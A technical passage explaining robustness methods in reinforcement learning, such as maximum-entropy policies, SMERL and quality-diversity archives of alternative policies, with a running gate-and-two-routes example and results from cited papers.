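In reinforcement learning, the usual way to average over models is domain randomisation. The simulator changes its settings, such as friction or the robot's weight, between training runs, and the program learns what works best on average. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this optimises for the average case rather than the worst case.

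How often an obstacle appears in training therefore determines how well the policy protects against it. Since the break-even rate is 1 in 48, a program without memory should learn the short route if the gate is locked in 1% of training runs, and the long route if it is locked in 5%. A planner who worries about a rare obstacle can include it in training more often than it occurs in reality, but the policy will then do worse on average in normal conditions.

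### Adding robustness after training

Both robust training and domain randomisation require the planner to decide, before training starts, what might go wrong. Herremans and colleagues tested a way to make a trained policy more robust without retraining it. They started with programs trained by MBPO, the method from *When to Trust Your Model* that uses short simulated runs. MBPO produces a policy, a learned model and an estimate of each state's value.

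Before every move, one method simulates many sequences of actions in the learned model. After each simulated step, it shifts the predicted state a short distance in the direction that most lowers the state's estimated value. It then picks the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions. The largest allowed shift defines the uncertainty set. Because the shift is a distance between states, the set can include outcomes that the model gives zero probability.

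Tests of this method used two simulated robots: Hopper, which hops on one leg, and Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target. The tests varied the torso mass and friction for Hopper, and the damping and gear ratio for Reacher. Each test used 5 separately trained programs and 20 runs per program. In every case, performance fell less than with the original policy.

Some of the improvement on Reacher came from looking ahead, since a version without the pessimistic shifts also did better than the original policy. On Hopper, the improvement usually came from the shifts. Performance there was stable when the limit on the size of the shifts was between 0.045 and 0.075, but got worse at 0.12.

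The method was still vulnerable to errors in its learned model. It stops a simulation when the predictions from several versions of the model diverge. Without this check, the method did worse on Reacher than the original policy, which Herremans and colleagues attribute to model exploitation.

Looking ahead also takes time. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, each decision took 0.015 seconds for Reacher, looking 5 steps ahead, and 0.09 seconds for Hopper, looking 20 steps ahead (about 11 decisions per second). The listed settings for Hopper use 40 steps, which presumably takes longer.

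The results are encouraging but limited to two fairly simple tasks. Herremans and colleagues chose the settings by hand and adjusted them until robustness stopped improving, which may make the method look better than it would under untested changes. They also acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. The shifts lower a state's value in the original model, whereas a true robust MDP would use its worst-case value.

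### When no single route is safe

Suppose there is a barrier either at the gate or between L4 and L5, but not both. The agent can always reach the goal, at a cost of 6 if the barrier is at the gate and 4 if it is between L4 and L5.

All 512 deterministic memoryless policies, which fix one action per state, have a worst case of 100. To reach the goal when the gate is blocked, a policy has to take the long route and go forward at every stop on it. When the barrier is between L4 and L5, the same policy takes the robot to L4 and keeps it there, pushing at the barrier. A policy that reaches the goal through the gate fails in the same way when the gate is blocked.

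Robust value iteration can't help either. The set isn't rectangular, because the two barriers are in different states and only one can be present. The smallest rectangular set that contains both models also contains a model in which both routes are blocked, where every policy has a cost of 100.

A robot with memory can do much better. If it tries the gate once and turns back after a failed push, it needs 4 moves when the gate is open and 11 when it is blocked. Choosing the route by a coin toss at the start also helps, though less in this case. The average cost is then 53 when the gate is blocked and 52 when the long route is blocked.

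Grand-Clément analyses a similar problem in which the robot faces the same choice again and again. One of two actions always leads to a state that earns 1, and the other always leads to a state that earns nothing. After either one, the robot returns to the start. It doesn't know which action is the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case expected returns are:

| Policy | Worst-case return |
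|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 |
| A coin toss every time | 2.37 |
| Try one action, and switch for good if it fails | 3.84 |
| A coin toss the first time, then the action that works | 4.29 |
| Knowing the good action from the start | 4.74 |

Remembering the first result helps more here than choosing at random, because that result shows which action works. If nature could swap the two actions between tries, the result would be useless, and the robot could do no better than toss a coin each time.

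## How randomised policies spread the risk over several routes

A robot that sometimes takes the long route will sometimes reach the goal when the gate is locked. The planner could set the probability of taking that route by hand. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the optimisation determines it instead, because the objective includes a bonus for random choices.

### Reward plus a bonus for randomness

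Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), it is

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s).

This is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a coin toss. A maximum-entropy policy maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t [ r(s, a) + α H(s) ],

where the sum runs over time steps. The number α, called the temperature, sets how much reward the planner will give up for randomness. At α = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP.

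Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, give the solution for deterministic dynamics. If action a leads to s′, its value is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γα ln Σ exp( Q(s′, b)/α ),

where the sum runs over the actions b available in s′. The optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), a rule known as the softmax. As α falls towards zero, the logarithm approaches γ times the largest Q, and the equation turns into the ordinary Bellman equation.

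In the two-route example, suppose for now that the robot makes only one random choice, between the two complete routes. The short route has a return of −4 and the long one has a return of −6, so the robot is e^(2/α) times as likely to take the short route.

| Temperature | Chance of the short route | Cost, gate open | Success, gate locked | Cost, gate locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 100 |
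| 0.5 | 0.98 | 4.04 | 2% | 98 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 4.24 | 12% | 89 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 4.54 | 27% | 75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 40% | 62 |

At temperature 2, the robot takes about half a move longer on average than it would under the optimal deterministic policy when the gate is open. When the gate is locked, it reaches the goal in 27% of attempts, while the deterministic policy never reaches it.

If the planner knows the chance that the gate is locked, randomising between the routes does no better on average than always taking the better route. Always taking the long route gives the best worst-case result if only the gate can fail.

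Randomising helps when the planner can't predict which route will fail. At temperature 2, the robot succeeds in 73% of attempts if the long route is blocked instead of the gate, while a policy that always takes the same route fails every time in one of these two cases. Randomising also helps when several robots set out and only one has to arrive. If ten robots choose independently at temperature 2, at least one takes the long route 96% of the time.

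### Pushing a puck round an obstacle

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. They trained the arm on an empty table, then tested it with three blocks, each 3 cm wide, placed roughly halfway between the puck and the goal.

The maximum-entropy policy came from soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning method, with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. According to the paper's main text, the comparison policy came from TD3, a method without an entropy bonus, but the appendix describes the same SAC code with the coefficient cut to 0.00001. Each policy had 100 attempts of 100 steps from the same starting position.

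The standard policy always pushed the puck along the same path and almost always hit the blocks when they were in place. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many paths, some of which still led to the goal. The paper plots the success rates but doesn't list them. Eysenbach (2021), in a blog post also titled *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, says that the maximum-entropy policy still reached the goal in a large fraction of trials.

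In another test, a standard policy and a maximum-entropy policy each controlled an arm that had to insert a peg into a hole. For each policy, the researchers searched for the hole position that made it do worst. Both policies always succeeded when the hole could move by up to 1 cm. When it could move by up to 2 cm, the standard policy almost never succeeded, while the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials. Neither could do the task when the hole could move farther than that.

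In a third test, Eysenbach and Levine knocked the puck aside after 20 steps. Policies trained with different entropy coefficients all did well without the knock, but only the policy trained with the largest coefficient still did well after the larger knocks.

### A lower bound on the worst case

Eysenbach and Levine also proved a theorem that connects maximum-entropy training with robust MDPs. It applies to episodes of N steps with positive rewards, and it replaces each reward with a pessimistic one:

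r̄(s, a) = (1/N) ln r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state.

The logarithm makes the reward pessimistic, since it penalises a very low reward more than it credits a very high one. Let J̄ be the policy's maximum-entropy score in the nominal model with this reward. By the theorem, the policy's return is at least N exp(J̄) under every transition model in a certain set around the nominal one. Maximum-entropy training with the pessimistic reward therefore raises a lower bound on the worst-case return.

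The proof turns changes in the dynamics into changes in the reward. The return in a changed world equals an average over runs in the nominal model, with each run weighted by how much more likely the change makes it. Taking logarithms turns these weights into terms added to the rewards. An opponent who can alter rewards does most harm by lowering them for the actions the policy uses most, and can do less harm to a policy that spreads its choices.

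The set contains every model P̃ for which the average, over the policy's runs in the nominal model P, of

Σ over time steps of ln Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) / P̃(s′ | s, a) ]

is at most some budget ε. The inner sum runs over all actions available in the current state and all next states that P allows. Eysenbach and Levine show that ε is at least the policy's total expected entropy, so this minimum rises as the policy becomes more random.

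### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't cover a locked gate. In the nominal model, a push at S2 leads to S3 with probability 1. If someone locks the gate, the true probability is 0 and the ratio is 1/0. The divergence is then infinite, so no finite budget includes the lock. This holds even if the policy never pushes at the gate, as long as it sometimes visits S2, because the inner sum covers all available actions. A finite budget can include a very stiff gate. If 99% of pushes fail, the ratio is 100, and the logarithm at S2 is only ln 101, or about 4.6.

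The divergence can also be infinite for milder changes. In one of the paper's worked examples, the next state is normally distributed around a predicted value. Eysenbach and Levine note that shifting this value makes the divergence infinite unless the true dynamics are also noisier than the model.

A solid block makes some movements of the puck impossible, so the theorem probably doesn't cover the puck test either. The test supports the simpler explanation that a policy with many paths may still have one open when others are blocked.

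The theorem also requires training on the pessimistic reward, whereas the puck test used the usual one. The pessimistic reward is difficult to estimate when some states are more random than others. Dividing the log reward by N also gives entropy a very large weight, equivalent to a temperature of N on the total log reward. In a 100-step episode, an action that multiplied every reward by 2.7 would be only about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as its alternative, if their later entropy bonuses were the same.

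The minimum budget alone also doesn't show that the policy can tolerate any change, at least in a finite MDP. At a state with two actions, the logarithm is at least ln 2 for every model, including the nominal one, because each action contributes at least 1 to the inner sum. The policy's entropy at that state is at most ln 2. A budget equal to the policy's entropy therefore excludes even the nominal model unless the policy is completely random. The actual budget may be larger than this minimum.

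*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining reward changes so that leaving the reward unchanged counts as zero. The worst-case return is then the ordinary return minus the budget, minus α times the gap between the policy's entropy and that of a completely random choice.

When the dynamics can change, no entropy bonus can give the exact worst-case return for every reward function. Suppose every reward is 1. The return is then the same in every transition model, so the worst case equals the ordinary return and the bonus has to be zero. Since entropy depends only on the policy and the nominal model, the bonus would also have to be zero for all other rewards, even when a change in the dynamics lowers the return. A bound like Eysenbach and Levine's is still possible, but a planner who needs the exact worst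 case has to solve a robust MDP.

### The price when nothing changes

A maximum-entropy policy's expected return falls short of the best return by at most the temperature α times the policy's expected total entropy. For the single choice between two routes, this limit is α ln 2, or 1.39 moves at α = 2, and the actual loss is 0.54 moves. If the policy randomises at every step, the limit grows with the effective horizon, reaching 69α with two actions and γ = 0.99.

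The loss can be severe in tasks that need precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which a program first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, it earns 1 if its next action falls within a band covering one-tenth of the range, and loses 20 otherwise. On the bad branch, it loses 1 whatever it does. A program that can aim accurately should take the good branch.

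The range of actions has width 2, and a uniform choice over a range of width w has entropy ln w. At temperature 1, the good branch is therefore worth about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 and the bad branch about −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. The bad branch is better under the maximum-entropy objective, so more training can't help. SAC settled on the bad branch, while PPO, a common method that doesn't maximise entropy, settled on the good one.

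Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure in a simulated four-rotor drone that had to follow a path. SAC learned to fly the drone with simplified dynamics, but with realistic dynamics it always failed, while PPO succeeded. They suggest that such tasks have critical moments when only a narrow range of actions keeps the drone under control.

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparable trade-off when policies are penalised for complexity, which is related to entropy but not the same. Programs learned in a sequence of 20 environments, with 100 episodes in each. A stronger penalty led to lower final performance in every environment but a smaller drop after each switch. Part of that difference may arise because performance was already lower before the switch.

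### Random actions beside a hazard

On the path along the cliff edge, a random step can take the agent over the edge. The softmax makes actions with lower returns less likely, but never impossible. If stepping off lowers the return by 100 compared with a safe step, the agent is e^(−100/α) times as likely to step off as to take the safe step, where α is the temperature. This ratio is negligible at a temperature of 2, but 0.7% at a temperature of 20.

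A maximum-entropy policy can reduce the risk by acting more randomly in some places than in others. Eysenbach and Levine tested this in a navigation task with penalised regions near the start and open space beyond. Their policy moved predictably past the penalised regions and more randomly afterwards, and it often got round a new L-shaped obstacle. The standard policy always hit the obstacle. With the same amount of noise added to all its actions, it could get round the obstacle but also entered the penalised regions.

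The entropy bonus can even keep a policy away from a hazard. Massiani and colleagues point out that if a policy takes only safe actions, its entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions. Three of the four moves are safe beside the cliff, so the maximum there is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, while one row higher all four are safe and the maximum rises to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In their version of the cliff, raising the temperature moved the most likely path further from the edge and made it longer.

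One method trains with random actions but then always takes the most likely one, to avoid accidental falls. A large enough finite penalty for failure provably makes these most likely actions the same as they would be under a strict ban on unsafe actions. In tests with noise added to the actions, the policies were generally safer when training had used a higher temperature.

In the gate example, always taking the most likely route removes the benefit of randomising. The short route is the most likely choice at every temperature above zero, so the robot fails every time the gate is locked.

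Random behaviour can also make bad outcomes worse even when the model is correct. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any temperature, there are MDPs in which an entropy bonus worsens the average of the worst outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount. The bonus rewards varied actions whether or not they make the return less predictable.

### Choosing a route once or at every step

So far, the robot in the two-route example has made one random choice, at the start. The standard objective rewards randomness at every stop, where the robot can also turn back. The table compares randomising once with randomising at every stop. The policies that randomise at every stop were computed as if there were no cap on moves.

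| Temperature | When the robot randomises | Average moves, gate open | Success within 100 moves, gate locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once, at the start | 4.04 | 2% |
| 0.5 | At every stop | 4.19 | 2% |
| 1 | Once, at the start | 4.24 | 12% |
| 1 | At every stop | 6.38 | 40% |

At temperature 1, a robot that randomises at every stop turns back from S2 about one time in six, so it can escape from a locked gate. But it wanders so much that it needs more moves than the long route takes, even when the gate is open. The robot with memory, which turns back after one failed push, does far better whether the gate is locked or open.

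Randomising at every stop fails at temperature 2. A coin toss earns a bonus of 2 ln 2 = 1.39, which is more than the penalty for a move, so the robot gains by staying away from the goal. Even with the gate open, it reaches the goal in only 30% of attempts and makes about 98 moves on average, out of a maximum of 100.

Randomising at every step may also fail to produce different routes. If a robot drifts 1 cm to the left or right at random on each of 100 steps, it typically ends up about 10 cm from its original line. If it instead chose a direction at random once and kept it for all 100 steps, it would end up 100 cm away. Ashlag and colleagues argue that the usual bonus for randomness tends to spread a policy's random choices along a single main path, where a large obstacle can stop every attempt.

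They therefore tested a bonus for state entropy, which is high when a policy divides its time evenly among many states. They trained a simulated arm to push a puck and then put a wall in the way, much as Eysenbach and Levine had done. The policy with the state-entropy bonus succeeded much more often than the one with only the usual bonus. It also did better in a grid after a large wall blocked part of the way. When small obstacles were scattered over the whole grid, both policies did better than one without a bonus, and the one with only the usual bonus did slightly better than the other.

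The comparison used 25 training runs per method and the largest bonuses that reduced performance in the original task by less than 5%. The state-entropy policies also received some of the usual bonus to keep training stable, so the test doesn't show what state entropy does alone. The accompanying theorem doesn't cover a locked gate, because its measure of change becomes infinite if a state that the policy used to visit becomes unreachable, as S3 does.

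State entropy is also harder to estimate, because one run shows only one route. If the planner scores each run separately, the best policy may be a deterministic one that always takes the longest route, because that route visits the most states. In the puck task, state entropy's advantage over the usual bonus became uncertain when training used only four runs per estimate. Performance without the wall hardly changed, so a planner who tested only the original task would not have noticed the problem.

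## How to find and use a set of different good policies

When the gate is locked, a robot that picks its route at random at temperature 2 reaches the goal in 27% of attempts. Its tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first, because failures don't change the probabilities it uses to choose. A planner can instead store the two routes as separate policies and let the robot switch after a failure. A stored set of policies that all do the task well, but in different ways, is called a policy repertoire.

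### Choosing after the change

A planner has to settle on a robust policy before finding out which model is true. The objective from the section on robust planning reflects this order:

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ].

With a repertoire, the planner chooses a set of policies Π in advance, and the robot picks one of them once it is in the changed world:

max over Π of [ min over P in U of ( max over π in Π of R(π, P) ) ].

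The last "max" comes after the "min", so the robot's choice can depend on P. This objective is never lower than the robust one, because the planner can include the robust policy in Π.

A single policy can have a much higher worst-case cost than a set of policies Π. Suppose any one of the ten forward moves in the two-route example may be blocked. Every policy that fixes one action per state then has a worst-case cost of 100. If Π contains both routes, one of them is open whichever move is blocked, so the worst-case cost is 6. The same pair also handles the earlier problem of a barrier on one route or the other, where no single memoryless policy was safe.

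The objective doesn't include the time and effort spent finding out which policy works. Suppose the robot tries the short route first. If it hasn't arrived after 4 moves, someone carries it back to the start, and it takes the long route.

| Plan | Nothing blocked | Short route blocked | Long route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route only | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| Long route only | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Coin toss, one attempt | 5 | 53 | 52 |
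| Short route, then long route if it fails | 4 | 10 | 4 |

If the gate is the only thing that can be locked, and it is locked with probability b, the plan with a second attempt averages 4(1 − b) + 10b = 4 + 6b, which is less than the long route's 6 as long as b is below 1/3. With a single attempt, b had to be below 1/48.

No repertoire helps if both routes are blocked.

### How SMERL trains policies to differ

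In a small model, a planner can see the alternative good policies, but a program that learns by trial and error usually finds one and stops looking. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, compare such a program to a walker who knows only the shortest path through a forest. A walker who also knows longer paths can take one of those when the shortest is closed. Their method, SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), trains several policies in a single, unchanged world and rewards them for behaving differently from one another.

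SMERL first trains an ordinary policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), the method from the puck test in the previous section. It uses this policy's return, R*, as an estimate of the best possible return.

A single neural network learns all the policies in the set. Its input includes the state and a number z, which selects the policy. The program draws z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so each episode follows a single policy.

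A second network, the discriminator, learns to guess z from the state the robot is in. The bonus for visiting state s is

ln q(z | s) − ln p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct z, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that z in the first place.

Suppose there are two policies in the two-route example. If both take the short route, the discriminator can only guess, so q = p = 1/2 and the bonus is zero everywhere. If one takes the long route instead, every stop after the start identifies the policy, so the bonus at each of those stops is ln 1 − ln(1/2) ≈ 0.69.

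The program receives this bonus, multiplied by a weight α and added to the ordinary reward, only in episodes whose return is at least R* − ε. Without this condition, a policy could earn bonuses by doing something distinctive but useless.

The condition also limits dawdling. A robot on the short route could collect more bonuses by walking back and forth between S1 and S2. Two extra moves cost 2 and earn 2 × 0.69α, so this pays if α is above 1.44, and Kumar and colleagues used α = 10. With ε = 2, the robot can afford only one such detour. (They describe the total bonus as a lower bound on how much the robot's path reveals about z. That can't be right in general, because a path can't reveal more than ln 2 about a choice between two policies, and here the bonuses add up to several times that. The average bonus per step would be a valid bound.)

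In a changed world, the robot runs each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return.

### Tests with obstacles, forces and failed motors

Kumar and colleagues first trained six policies to cross a square arena from one corner to the opposite one. SMERL's policies took clearly separate paths, while nearly all of SAC's paths were straight lines.

They then trained five policies for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged "cheetah", a walker and a one-legged hopper. They changed the world by adding an obstacle, pushing on one joint from time step 10 to 15, or switching off some motors for up to 100 steps. The comparison included SAC with one policy, SAC with five policies but no bonus for differing from each other, and a method that trains against an opponent that pushes the robot.

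SMERL did at least as well as both versions of SAC for every body and every kind of change. The version of SAC with five policies usually beat the version with one, so part of SMERL's advantage comes from having five attempts. The policy trained against an opponent did better than a single SAC policy when forces were applied or motors failed, but worse when there were obstacles, despite having five times as much training. When the walker's motors failed, SMERL did worse than a simpler method that gave the bonus regardless of return. Every method failed most of the tests with the largest changes.

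The next table shows why it can help to have several policies to choose from. It gives the returns, from one training run, of SMERL's five cheetah policies under different forces. The reward is minus the distance to the goal, so returns closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
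| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 |
| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 |

Policy 5 is the best without a force, at −72.3. At a force of 300, it scores −424.1, while policy 1 scores −222.7. Policy 3 is the worst without a force but by far the best at a force of 500. Some of these differences are probably noise, since a force of 100 seems to improve policy 3.

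In a clearer example, the hopper's best policy earned 663.9 without a force but only 191.0 at a force of 90. Another policy earned 630.8 without a force, about 5% less, and 635.2 at a force of 90.

Having several policies to choose from made no difference when the cheetah met an obstacle, because policy 5 was the best at every height. Kumar and colleagues had used one of these obstacle tests to choose ε and α, so the results of that test aren't fully independent evidence. Their main comparison used only three training runs per method.

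### Which changes the theory covers

The theory behind SMERL covers a changed world if the best policy there also earns a return within ε of the best in the original world, and produces the same runs with the same probabilities in both worlds.

The theory covers a locked gate if ε is at least 2. With the gate locked, the best policy is the long route, which works the same way in both worlds and has a return 2 lower than the short route's in the original world. The theory doesn't cover a gate that sticks on half of all pushes, because the short route is still best but its runs now include failed pushes. It therefore leaves out some mild changes that a stored policy would handle well. It also doesn't strictly cover a push on a robot's joint, which alters every policy's movements at least slightly.

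For the changes it does cover, Kumar and colleagues argue that the most diverse set of near-optimal policies also solves the max-min-max objective. Their argument requires storing at least as many policies as there are deterministic policies within ε of the best. In the two-route example with ε = 2, that means 40 policies, of which 32 take the short route and differ only in what they would do on the long one, and 8 take the long route and differ only in what they would do on the short one. Two of them are enough to survive any single blockage. In a larger problem, the full set would be too large to store, so the theory supports the general idea of storing diverse policies more than it supports storing only five.

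### How much return to give up

The margin ε determines which alternatives the repertoire can include. Kumar and colleagues tried margins of 10%, 20% and 30% of SAC's return on the cheetah and found that 10% worked best. In the two-route example, a 10% margin would allow a cost of at most 4.4 and exclude the long route, whose cost is 50% higher than the short route's.

In a small model, the planner can calculate the margin by blocking each move that the optimal policy uses, one at a time, and solving the model again. Blocking any one of the four moves on the short route makes the long route optimal, so the planner needs a margin of 2 moves and only two policies. The planner has to solve the model once for each move the optimal policy uses, and there can be many such moves when outcomes are uncertain.

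Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, require every policy to stay within the margin. Their method finds the best policy first and then adds others one at a time. Each new policy should be as different as possible from the earlier ones while earning at least a chosen fraction of the best average reward, such as 90%. A lower fraction allows more policies, so the set can be more varied.

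A planner can also let difference and return compete in one objective. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from

Σ f_i − Σ √(f_i f_j) exp(−d_ij² / ℓ²).

f_i is the return of policy i, which must be positive, and d_ij is the distance between the behaviour of policies i and j. The second sum runs over all pairs, and ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be to count as different. Two identical policies with return f score 2f − f = f, so the copy adds nothing, while two very different policies with the same return score almost 2f.

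With four or more identical policies, making one of them worse raises the score under this objective, because the penalties fall by more than the first sum does. When Hedayatian and colleagues trained simulated humanoids this way, the policies learned to fail and never recovered, and the best one had an average return of 282. Their method, RePPO, therefore always gives the task reward its full weight and limits the pressure on policies to differ. With RePPO, the best policy's average return was 8,336.

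Training policies to be different still lowers their returns. On one version of the cheetah, 32 policies trained with RePPO had a mean return of 4,419, less than half the 9,125 of 32 policies trained independently. The gap between the best policies was much smaller, with a return of 9,536 for RePPO and 10,185 for independent training.

If a robot normally uses its best policy and needs the others only after a failure, the best policy's return matters more than the mean return of the set. Storing worse alternatives doesn't lower the best policy's return. Training policies to differ can even uncover a better one. In the submarine game Seaquest, independently trained policies all stayed near the sea floor, and the best in each set scored 1,907 on average. With RePPO, some policies moved to shallower water, and the best scored 3,382.

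### What counts as a different policy

Comparing where two policies go is a better way to measure their difference than counting the states where they choose different actions. Two of the 32 short-route policies can disagree at all five stops on the long route and still take identical paths.

Zahavy and colleagues find a set of different good policies using successor features, which are a policy's long-run averages of chosen features of the state and action, such as speed or height. They reward each new policy for having successor features that correlate little with those of earlier policies. In simulated standing and walking tasks, this produced visibly different ways of moving.

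Two other ways to get a diverse set of policies have weaknesses. Training with a discriminator can get stuck with a set less varied than it could be, depending on where training starts. Optimising a set for the worst possible reward function may not produce any variety, because one policy can do as well in the worst case as any larger set.

That second result doesn't carry over to blocked routes. It relies on the average of two possible reward functions also being a possible reward function, and on a policy's return under that average being the average of its returns under the two. If either the gate is locked or the long route is blocked, there is no possibility halfway between them, and two stored policies do much better than any memoryless one.

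Another approach, quality-diversity optimisation, builds an archive of different policies. Researchers describe each policy by a few numbers, such as the share of time that each of a robot's feet touches the ground, and divide the range of these numbers into cells. The archive keeps the best policy found in each cell. However, someone has to choose which numbers to use, and may leave out differences that matter later.

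*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives the descriptions from visit frequencies instead. The method runs a policy several times, passes every state and action it visits through many randomly chosen cosine functions, and averages the results, giving later steps less weight. The distance between two policies' averages approximates a standard measure of the distance between their visit frequencies, and the approximation improves with more runs and more functions. Unlike total variation distance, this measure treats nearby states as similar. The method then reduces the averages to a few numbers that capture most of the variation among policies, giving more weight to policies with high returns.

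They tested the archives on a simulated two-legged walker by changing the ground's friction or the robot's mass. Each method's score adds up the return of its best policy over the whole range of changes.

| Method | Changed friction | Changed mass |
|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 1430 | 296 |
| Aurora (learns its descriptions from the states visited) | 1309 | 261 |
| LSTM-Aurora (learns them from whole runs) | 1226 | 272 |
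| DvD-ES (trains a small set to differ) | 1204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 496 | 71 |
| Archive with hand-chosen descriptions | 30 | 13 |

AutoQD beat the next best method by about 9% on both changes. The bottom row uses the same search algorithm as AutoQD, so the choice of description made a large difference here. But this is only one task, and hand-chosen descriptions did much better on some others. For another simulated walker, they produced a set that combined variety and return better than AutoQD's. The scores also don't include the attempts a robot would need to find the best policy in an archive.

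AutoQD has trouble when policies can easily differ without doing the task well. On the cheetah, it found many policies that slid forward slowly with slightly different joint movements. A planner who looks only at visit frequencies can also miss a fault in a repertoire. For example, the policy that turns back at L3 has the same visit frequencies as any other short-route policy.

A method for finding diverse policies makes them differ only in the features it uses to describe them. Hedayatian and colleagues trained sets of five language models on mathematics problems and described their solutions by features of the writing, such as the share of computer code. One model added Python code to 92% of its solutions, almost always after it had solved the problem in prose. The models differed mostly in how they presented their solutions, not in how they solved the problems, so if one model's approach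 had been wrong, most of the others would probably have been wrong too.

### How many policies to keep

A large archive may contain few real alternatives. Hedayatian and colleagues compared sets of 32 policies for the simulated humanoid with archives of several hundred, after discarding any policy with less than 10% of the best return. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an estimate of the number of distinct behaviours. The score is 1 if all policies behave alike and equals the number of policies if they are all very different.

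| Method | Policies kept | Mean return | Best return | Distinct behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 32 | 6744 | 8601 | 1.3 |
| RePPO | 32 | 6130 | 8190 | 6.4 |
| PPGA archive | 598 | 6298 | 9907 | 3.0 |
| DCRL-ME archive | 749 | 4263 | 7594 | 3.3 |

Training 32 times from different random starting points produced barely more than one behaviour, so repeating the training doesn't reliably produce alternatives. PPGA found the best single policy, with about a third more training than the others. On two of the other three tasks, at least one archive was more varied than RePPO's set. All these figures come from the world in which the policies were trained, and variety there doesn't guarantee that any of the policies will work after a particular change.

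If the total amount of training is fixed, each policy in a larger set gets less of it. Increasing RePPO's set from 8 to 64 humanoid policies raised the number of distinct behaviours from 3.8 to 7.0, but most of that increase came by 32 policies. The mean return was about 6,200 with 16 or 32 policies and fell to 5,522 with 64.

Every extra policy may also need a trial after the world changes. Five trials may be acceptable for a simulated hopper, but a thousand are too many for most real robots. If 10 policies in an archive of 1,000 work in the changed world, a robot that tries the archived policies in random order needs about 91 trials on average to find one that works.

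### How to choose among the stored policies

SMERL's rule of one trial per policy works well if outcomes are predictable, but a single trial can mislead when there is more randomness. Suppose each push at the gate works with probability 1/4. The short route takes 7 moves on average and the long route takes 6, but the short route looks better in the 44% of trials where the gate opens within two pushes. Choosing it by mistake adds only one move per run on average. If each push works with probability 1/20, the short route looks better in about 10% of trials, and the robot then needs an average of 23 moves on every later run.

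Picking the highest of several noisy returns also brings back the optimiser's curse, so the winning return overstates how good the policy is. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by running the selected policy five more times and reporting the average of those runs.

A robot with a large archive of policies needs a better way to search it than trying every one. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that switches policies in the middle of a task. The agent carries objects through simulated rooms, and a language model plans its actions. Each policy is a set of written instructions for the language model about when to look around, how to judge progress, when to commit to an action and what to do after repeated failures.

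An archive sorts these policies by how much of their activity gathers information and how consistently they advance the task. If the agent makes no progress for 10 steps, the program restores the last checkpoint and switches to the policy farthest from the current one in the archive, excluding any it has tried since that checkpoint. This rule makes sense if a small variation of a failing policy would probably fail too.

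With GPT-4 as the language model, the agent had a success score of 0.31 without switching policies and 0.47 with switching. When the program chose the new policy without considering how different it was, the score was 0.41. The choice of replacement seems to matter, though switching itself accounts for more of the gain. Some of that gain may come from returning to the checkpoint rather than from the new policy. Xu and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores.

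A similar fallback in a navigation task used a fixed policy most of the time and switched briefly to a policy from an archive whenever the fixed one stalled. The success rate rose from 35.2% to 37.3%, or about 39 more successes in 1,839 episodes. The difference is small enough that chance may explain part of it.

*Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fallback more directly. Its method trains policies with different parts of the neural network switched off. Each policy has its own stored experience and its own critic, a network that estimates the value of actions. These differences make the policies learn in different directions, even though they all have the same reward.

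After training, the researchers froze the archive and asked for particular combinations of speed and foot contact. If the first policy failed, the robot could try one backup from a fresh start. The full method succeeded in every hopper test, while versions with one component removed succeeded in 71% to 81%. These tests changed the robot's task but not its environment, so they don't show how well the backups would cope with an obstacle.

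### When the alternatives fail too

Suppose two routes end with the same bridge. Each route has its own gate, and the two gates and the bridge are each closed 5% of the time, independently. A robot that knows only one route fails 9.75% of the time. Knowing both lowers this to 5.2%, but adding more routes over the same bridge can't bring it below 5%.

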